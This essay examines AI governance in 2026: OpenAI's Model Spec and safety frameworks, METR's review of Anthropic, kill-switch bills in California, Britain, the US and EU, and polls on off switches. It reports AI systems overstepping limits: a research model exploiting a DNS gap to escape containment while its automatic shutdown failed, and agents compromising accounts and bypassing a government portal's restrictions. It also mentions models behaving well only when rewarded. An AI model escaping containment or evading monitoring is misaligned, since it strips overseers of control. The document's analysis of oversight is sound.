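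A new section on oversight in the revised Spec says models should support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and report any sign that oversight has been compromised. OpenAI separately tells them not to evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. At the same time, it removed passages telling models to love humanity and be curious, as part of what it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not style. Hinton would presumably object too, since he doubts that AI will stay obedient unless it cares about people.

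Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Researchers can test whether a model follows a rule, for example by giving it many chances to evade a shutdown and counting how often it does so, but they cannot easily measure good character. A company that relies on character therefore asks outsiders for more trust. However, character is supposed to cover the gaps that rules leave, so the company's models may behave better in situations nobody thought to test.

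OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from developers and users. Within those rules, developers direct their applications and users direct the work. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to restrict the models' discretion, but the question then becomes whether people can trust OpenAI, which writes the rules that nobody else in the chain can override.

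The company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, which it usually writes for zero to three months ahead. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. This last problem is the most serious for oversight, because a model that supported shutdown only when it expected a reward would look fine in training.

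OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with the March post to help track how closely models follow the Spec. Outsiders can check some of the company's promises by running these tests or writing harder ones. OpenAI also calls the Spec "a transparency and accountability tool", but "accountability" is an overstatement. Although the public can comment, and OpenAI says this feedback has led to many changes, its own staff give final approval. The Spec also gives no one outside the company the power to act if a model breaks one of its rules.

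### "Build trust" and the law

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names trust as a goal. Under the heading "Build trust", OpenAI says it consults experts inside and outside the company "to build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". The framework commits OpenAI not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

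O'Neill would ask whether the commitments deserve that confidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. These checks could stop a careless manager, but they would do less to stop leaders and board members who had agreed to take a risk.

Internal rules can still change what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two signs of growing risk. In August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Around the same time, OpenAI agents compromised accounts during an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement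 learning run on hold. The delay might have helped a competitor, so the decision is better evidence of intent than another statement of values would be.

Laws can make such commitments harder to abandon. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI notes that some of its internal practices "go beyond current legal requirements". That is to its credit, but those laws would not stop OpenAI from dropping the additional practices, for example after a change of management.

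### What the 35-second halt covers

OpenAI's figure for stopping a job can be compared with what happened in an actual emergency. On 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to OpenAI's incident report, as described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

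The total delay was up to about 2 hours and 48 minutes. OpenAI's 35 seconds would cover only the final step, after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. If an alert after 15 minutes had triggered a working 35-second halt, the run would have ended in less than 16 minutes, a large improvement. But even an instant halt would have saved only another 35 seconds, and the model would still have had up to 15 minutes outside its permitted environment before anyone knew.

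The September failure was one of reliability rather than speed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI has since started training models in environments with no internet connection, and it automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the kind of automatic stop that failed in September. To judge the new one, an outsider would want to know how many times OpenAI has tested it and how often it failed. The 35-second figure also doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a product from its customers, because Control Room covers research jobs.

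The incident report is more persuasive than the 35-second figure because publishing it hurt OpenAI. The company admitted that a safeguard had failed, and it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also said the model involved would not resume training. If a company disclosed only its successes, outsiders would have much less reason to believe them.

But the company still decides much of what the public learns and when, so even honest voluntary disclosures can be incomplete. One of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and Australian authorities learned of it only in September. Transluce separately reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when TechSpot published its account.

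Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The sentence does not identify who would require it. OpenAI hopes the documentation will eventually amount to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Those industries also have regulators who can refuse permission. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, but internal reviews cannot replace regulators with that power.

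### An outside evaluator contradicts Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal Anthropic data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

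The second finding makes the check more credible, because METR showed that it would publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR also found the problem in a document that Anthropic wrote to inform people about risk. Someone who relied on the August report alone would have underestimated how quickly the company's research was speeding up.

The terms of access limit what anyone else can verify, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that METR was studying, but readers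 cannot check whether each redaction served that purpose. METR wrote that even with full access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of relying only on Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR does not sell Claude and has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. Readers still depend on trust, as O'Neill argued they must. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce that dependence by reaching its own conclusions from the hidden evidence.

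METR's finding did not by itself oblige Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes such progress or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR can publish a different view of current models, but it cannot decide how Anthropic applies its own policy.

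Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants laws that would give outsiders more power. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement. If legislators adopted them, Anthropic could no longer end the evaluators' access whenever it became inconvenient. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei opens by asserting AI's great potential without really arguing for it. Like Altman and Brockman, Amodei asks readers to share a hope about AI before he proposes controls.

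### Doubts among the companies' own staff

Employees can see evidence that outsiders cannot. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Axios said both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

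Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Its point about internal models is especially important because many controls apply when a company releases a product. The September escape happened during research, so a law that covered only released models would not have covered it.

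The account cannot show how many employees hold these views, and worried staff may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to reporters. But it is consistent with the companies' disclosures about containment failures. It also weakens any appeal to trust the experts, because some experts distrust the models they are building.

### Does the "Zero Trust" criticism still apply?

In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups criticised companies for welcoming regulation while framing it to exempt the products they were already selling. For example, a company could warn about dangerous future systems and ask for rules that applied only to those. The groups wanted governments to enforce existing laws at once, set clear prohibitions and make companies prove that their systems were not harmful. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust"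 network checks every request, even those from inside the network.

The criticism fits part of the November 2026 proposal. Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence, and they also call for continuing to build smarter AI. A limit set above today's models would not restrict any product OpenAI now sells. The Frontier Governance Framework also focuses on severe dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and offers little to someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

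Other statements fit the criticism less well. OpenAI's pauses interrupted work on existing models, and the Model Spec applies to ChatGPT. Amodei's proposals would put evaluators inside Anthropic now, and six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. In 2026, companies also accept, at least in principle, more of the burden of proof than the 2023 criticism suggested, because a safety case requires the developer to argue that its system is safe.

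The larger disagreement now is over who judges a company's proof of safety. When OpenAI stopped training in September, it said it would resume after validating its own fixes and testing further. A "zero trust" rule would have required OpenAI to convince someone else before restarting.

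## How do lawmakers use these arguments?

Lawmakers can make a company convince an outsider before it continues, which the company's internal rules cannot do. When they debate whether to require this, they seldom ask the public to choose between trust and control. Supporters of binding rules often say that control will produce trust. Opponents tend to call a particular control costly, unworkable or misleading, and rarely claim that AI or its makers deserve to be trusted.

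Debates in California, Britain, Washington and Brussels show how politicians used these arguments, but not whether the arguments decided the outcome. A governor who gives one reason for a veto may have had others. Experiments on legislators could provide better evidence. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy, randomly varying the content. Legislators engaged with emails that told a story about as much as with emails that offered expert information. But the experiment measured engagement, such as clicks on links, rather than votes, and it did not compare arguments about trust with arguments about control.

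### California's shutdown requirement

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). This duty applied only to models that developers directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*), so it did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded and were running themselves. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

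The bill would therefore have controlled developers and required Californians to trust state officials to enforce it well. Legislators had already changed who those officials would be. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that they replaced the new department proposed in an earlier version, the Frontier Model Division, with a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing part of the state government.

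Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California AI bill because they thought it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Supporters said its rules were workable and that California should act because Congress had stalled. Brice describes how the technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, but the order of events does not show how much the lobbying influenced his decision.

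Newsom's best-known objection was about trust. In a passage that Engadget quotes, he wrote that the bill might give people "a false sense of security" about their control over AI because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He predicted that people would trust the law too much and overlook smaller models, which might turn out to be just as dangerous. He did not say that people should trust AI developers.

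This is a reasonable worry, but Newsom offered no evidence that a rule for large models would make people complacent about small ones. Legislators can also extend a law that covers too few dangerous models. That remedy conflicts with another of his objections, about cost and competition. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he thought the bill's "stringent" requirements could burden California's AI companies as they competed with the rest of the world. In these objections, he did not claim that developers were unable to build an off switch.

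Both sides used the same statistic. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom cited California's share of the world's leading AI companies, 32 of 50, as evidence of a lead worth protecting. Three groups that backed the bill cited the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), calling the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world". For them, having so many companies in one state meant that one state law could protect people everywhere.

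State legislators then turned to less demanding measures. New bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, requiring major developers to publish their safety and security protocols (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed California's bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. The law, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom said in his signing announcement that it "builds public trust".

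SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement but kept some support for monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the incidents covered by the law include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The state may therefore learn that a model has escaped supervision, but SB 53 does not require the developer to have a way to stop it. Newsom appealed to the public's confidence both when he rejected the stronger bill and when he signed the weaker one, so it is hard to predict from his language which controls he would accept.

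### Britain's "kill switch"

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give a minister an off switch for AI. Its 11 co-sponsors included Conservatives and a member of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru. Sobel worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes his warning that "superintelligent AI operating beyond human control could rival a nuclear strike". He also wrote an article for the group called "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch".

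Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* proposed "last-resort powers" for the Secretary of State to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them by order. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that this failure posed a "catastrophic risk". That term covered large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

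The amendment would have controlled data centre operators by requiring them to install shutdown equipment, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would have been an offence. The public would have had to trust the minister, but the amendment also placed checks on that minister. The minister would have had seven days to give Parliament a report explaining the order and would have had to seek a debate in both Houses. If the government closed premises or turned off systems itself, operators could have asked the High Court to cancel the government's requirements or award compensation.

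Frazier (2026) later criticised such proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, arguing that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Sobel's text specifies who could act and what they could stop, but is less clear about when they should. Closing a data centre could itself disrupt hospitals or banks, but the text does not require the minister to weigh that damage against the danger from the AI. By contrast, SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

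Sobel's amendment covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. It would probably not have applied to a model that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, unless the developer had also made the model available to such users.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment. He called it a "vital safety net" and a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (2026). The phrase "democratically accountable" addresses people who fear AI but also distrust officials, because it implies that Parliament would monitor whoever controlled the switch.

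The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's statement that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This objection is about feasibility and does not imply that AI companies are trustworthy or that ministers would misuse the power. Four days later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach either.

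Some people worried about AI agreed that a national switch would do little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the government's decision, according to the Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (Monitor, 2026). He thinks one country cannot operate such a switch without cooperation from AI providers and control over the whole infrastructure. An order to close a data centre in Slough would not stop a model running in Virginia. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

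But a switch that usually fails can still be worth having. The earlier calculation assumed a 90% chance that a system is safe, a possible loss of 1,000 units and a switch that costs 2. If the switch worked only 5% of the time, it would be worth 5 units before its cost and 3 afterwards. It would not be worth having if preparing for shutdowns, or ordering one by mistake, cost more than 5 units. To reject the power on practical grounds, the government would need to show that its cost outweighs even this limited protection, not just that Britain cannot turn off all AI.

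### Two British uses of trust and control

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a different argument in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its MPs wrote that Britain must spread AI through its economy but that "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". They cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They also listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and insufficient containment.

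The committee's MPs want developers to accept controls so that people and businesses can trust and rely on AI. They see this trust as a way to achieve growth, but they do not think companies' goodwill is enough to earn it. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act when the institute disagrees with it.

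The weak point in this argument is its assumption that control leads to trust. A power to halt AI might reassure people, or it might convince them that AI is dangerous. The teachers and doctors O'Neill described faced more checks but did not become more trusted. The committee's case for halting dangerous systems does not depend on this assumption, because preventing serious harm is worthwhile even if it doesn't make people more willing to use AI.

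Burnham used the language of control more forcefully. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. The first was that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong "and step in". The others were openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

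He gave this speech less than three months after his government rejected a power to step in. He promised to pass the same Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with a government amendment, but the amendment would only begin a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. In the meantime, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations.

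These positions can be consistent, since someone who thinks a national kill switch would not work could sensibly seek an international agreement instead. But a voter who heard only the speech might assume Burnham supported the kill switch. "Humans must remain in control" describes an outcome, and people who agree on the outcome can still oppose every particular way of achieving it.

### A voluntary accord and three American proposals

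The Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws, Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock dates the shift in its attitude to AI risk to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities.

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

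Under the accord, companies control their AI systems, and the public has to trust both the companies and the auditors they hire. The auditors could improve monitoring if they see enough and can publish what they find. But if every party meets the deadlines, some auditors may be in place before they have a common standard to apply. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment breaks no law, but it risks its reputation.

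Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July to strengthen AI oversight. It would create a national framework based on risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That took seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The summer version allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, Policy Gradients reports.

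One endorsement of the bill shows how talk of trust can support oversight. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers "who the government can actually count on". Freedman thinks AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so he wants the government to rely on specialists who answer for the results. But if developers choose who checks them, verifiers may compete by being lenient.

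A major dispute over these proposals was whether the federal government or the states should be in control. The summer version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Bullock considered that version the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The choice between federal and state rules could affect monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in California and New York, did not include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. Someone who supports strict oversight could therefore still oppose a federal oversight bill.

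By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What the public would still have to trust |
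|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | It sets no binding federal safety standards | The regulator's judgement about which models to block |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator's tests, and developers' conduct before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties; the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow | The evaluators' competence and independence |

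Schiff's bill would change what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. If a regulator can only block models, a company can go ahead until the regulator finds a reason to object, whereas a company that needs approval has to wait. Requiring approval is close to the burden of proof that the AI Now Institute and its allies wanted in 2023.

Requiring approval before release would have come too late for OpenAI's September escape. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the problem. However, most measures in the SAFE AI draft would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until about June 2028.

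Objections to American oversight also fall into different groups. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes federal opposition to state AI laws to concern that overregulation would discourage AI development. When politicians refer to a race with other countries, this objection is also about competition. Frazier's questions about who would use a kill switch, and when, are partly about whether officials can be trusted with one. A clearer law could answer many of those questions, but it would not address the objection that regulation discourages development.

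### The European Union's "trustworthy AI"

European Union (EU) officials have gone furthest in combining the trust and control arguments. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which lists human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that "trust is a must, not a nice to have". One purpose of the Act, according to its first article, is to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence".

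The rules that follow are binding. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A recruiter could use the button to halt a screening tool that was rejecting qualified applicants. This power is much smaller than Sobel's, which would have let a minister close a data centre. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now also evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

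European lawmakers want people to trust AI products, so they control the companies that make and use them. But they also trust developers of most kinds of high-risk system to assess their own compliance without an outside body. A European who relies on "trustworthy AI" may therefore be relying partly on a company's assessment of its own product, and on regulators to catch dishonest assessments.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance supports him, though "reliable AI" would sound less inviting in a law meant to encourage adoption. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a more practical objection in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the EU treats an AI system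 as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, although these are separate questions. Experts may judge a risk acceptable while the people exposed to it have good reasons to withhold their trust.

Justifying rules by the trust they will create makes those rules easier to weaken. If rules exist to encourage people to use AI, evidence that a rule slows adoption becomes an argument against it, even if the rule prevents harm. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the stop-button requirement, because technical standards were late and it wanted to reduce the burden on businesses.

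## How strongly does the public support monitoring, off switches and containment?

Pollsters with different methods and sponsors have found that most Americans want stricter oversight of AI, but the size of the majority varies. In one June 2026 survey, support for different measures ranged from 59% to 86%, partly because the pollster asked about them in different ways. The evidence on this question comes from polls and one survey experiment. None of it compares the language of trust with the language of control, but it shows the level of support that such rhetoric would have to shift.

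### Where the 86% comes from

Support was highest in the AI Policy Institute's survey of likely US voters (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). In that survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, 84% that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At most 8% disagreed with any statement. Support was similar across parties, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanting the off switch.

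The statement about Congress combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to prepare for it cannot answer accurately. Respondents also read that the risk is serious before they answer. None of the three statements mentions a cost or an opposing argument.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may also have raised these figures. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less thought than finding an objection. If 20% of respondents would have agreed with any statement, they would account for 20 of the 86 points, and if all of them actually opposed an off switch, true support would be 66%. Acquiescence could therefore exaggerate the majority a lot, but it would have to be extraordinarily common to create one. The institute could have measured it by showing half the sample a reversed statement, such as "A guaranteed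 off switch is unnecessary", but its published questions do not include one.

The AI Policy Institute has a position on what should follow from its results. It describes its work as "independent research and polling", but *New Polling* (2026), its release about surveys in closely fought districts and states, says voters "want lawmakers to act". A sponsor with a preferred answer can choose favourable questions without falsifying anything. The institute publishes all its wording, so readers can easily check its choices. In 2023 it also commissioned the established pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and it reports that the results matched closely. This supports its choice of respondents but not its choice of wording, because YouGov used the same wording.

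### Three ways of asking

The institute also asked about federal oversight in two ways. Some questions made respondents choose between options, while others gave them an argument from each side and then asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Format | Subject | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| | Congress should ensure the risk of losing control is addressed | 84% | 7% |
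| | No smarter-than-human AI before control is shown | 82% | 8% |
| Forced choice | Compulsory safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| | Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| | Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| | Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| | Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose | Compulsory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
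| | Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

In the table, support is about 20 points lower when people hear the other side, but those questions also cover different subjects. The institute never asked about the off switch in a forced choice or alongside an objection, so support for it might have held up better or worse than support for testing. It also never offered formal review as a statement to agree with.

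Formal review allows the closest to a fair comparison of question formats, because it appears in two. Support was 65% when respondents read arguments from both sides and 68% when they chose between formal review and light-touch oversight, so the format made little difference. The subject mattered more. Support for compulsory tests and support for national security testing differed by 12 points, even though the format was the same and respondents read in both cases that critics feared slower progress and too much government influence.

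The AI Policy Institute says most of its policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but the published wording only partly supports this. The choice between required and voluntary review included no argument for either. The choice between safeguards and no regulation omitted the objection that safeguards might slow innovation, and it produced the 78%, the highest figure among the forced choices. The three forced choices that included opposing arguments produced figures between 62% and 69%. That range is probably a better guide than 86% to how many people support binding oversight after hearing a brief objection. The institute acknowledges that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

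### How the alternative changes the answer

Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules. It was 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and other rules, which 47% preferred.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) incorrectly describes 47% support for a regulated data centre as "majority support". Support reached a majority, 73%, only when respondents had to choose between regulated and unregulated data centres and could not choose a ban. The release also reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans would accept a regulated data centre, but when a ban was an option, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, and Republicans preferred the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%.

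It is also unclear which rules increased support. The regulated option included safety requirements, security standards, transparency and protection against extreme risks, but also help for workers, such as retraining, so some respondents may have cared mainly about jobs. The comparison was probably not a randomised experiment either. The institute's report mentions split samples, but the published results give no separate group sizes for the data-centre questions, so the same people appear to have answered all of them. Someone who had just chosen a ban might have answered differently if the regulated option had come first.

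The same survey found a larger swing, which has received less attention, in support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was compulsory safeguards. This 42-point fall is more than twice the fall for data centres. The answers are consistent if many people like safeguards best, a ban second and no regulation least. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 29% of them must have held that order, because 63% and 66% (the share who preferred safeguards to a ban) add up to 129%.

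Support for a strict proposal may be lower when a poll also offers a milder alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until developers prove it safe, almost the same as the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. Many supporters of the pause might have chosen binding safeguards instead if the survey had offered that option.

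### What other pollsters found

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of US adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The institute's figure for an off switch was also 86%, but the match is a coincidence because the questions asked about different measures. The Quinnipiac result shows that oversight can attract very high support even when the question mentions a drawback.

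Slower development may not seem much of a drawback to people who already want it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) in October that AI is developing too fast. In the Quinnipiac survey, 47% wanted US companies to slow development, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Surveys would test support more rigorously if they included a drawback that affects people directly, such as losing access to a service they use at work.

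About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Like Burnham's speech, the question named a goal rather than a specific measure, and it is easy to call a goal important. Nearly as many respondents gave the same rating to protecting workers, but only about half gave it to promoting innovation, so they did distinguish between goals.

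In the spring of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of US adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% chose the middle option, "about the right amount", and 8% said too much. The question did not ask respondents to agree with a statement, so acquiescence cannot explain the majority. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The overall figure was 68% by July, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the rise is small enough to be chance.

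Opposition to local data centres changed much faster, rising from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. Most of the same people took part both times, so the rise mainly reflects changed minds. People's spring and summer answers were only moderately correlated (0.55). Opinions about AI infrastructure, at least, are unsettled enough for events and arguments to change them.

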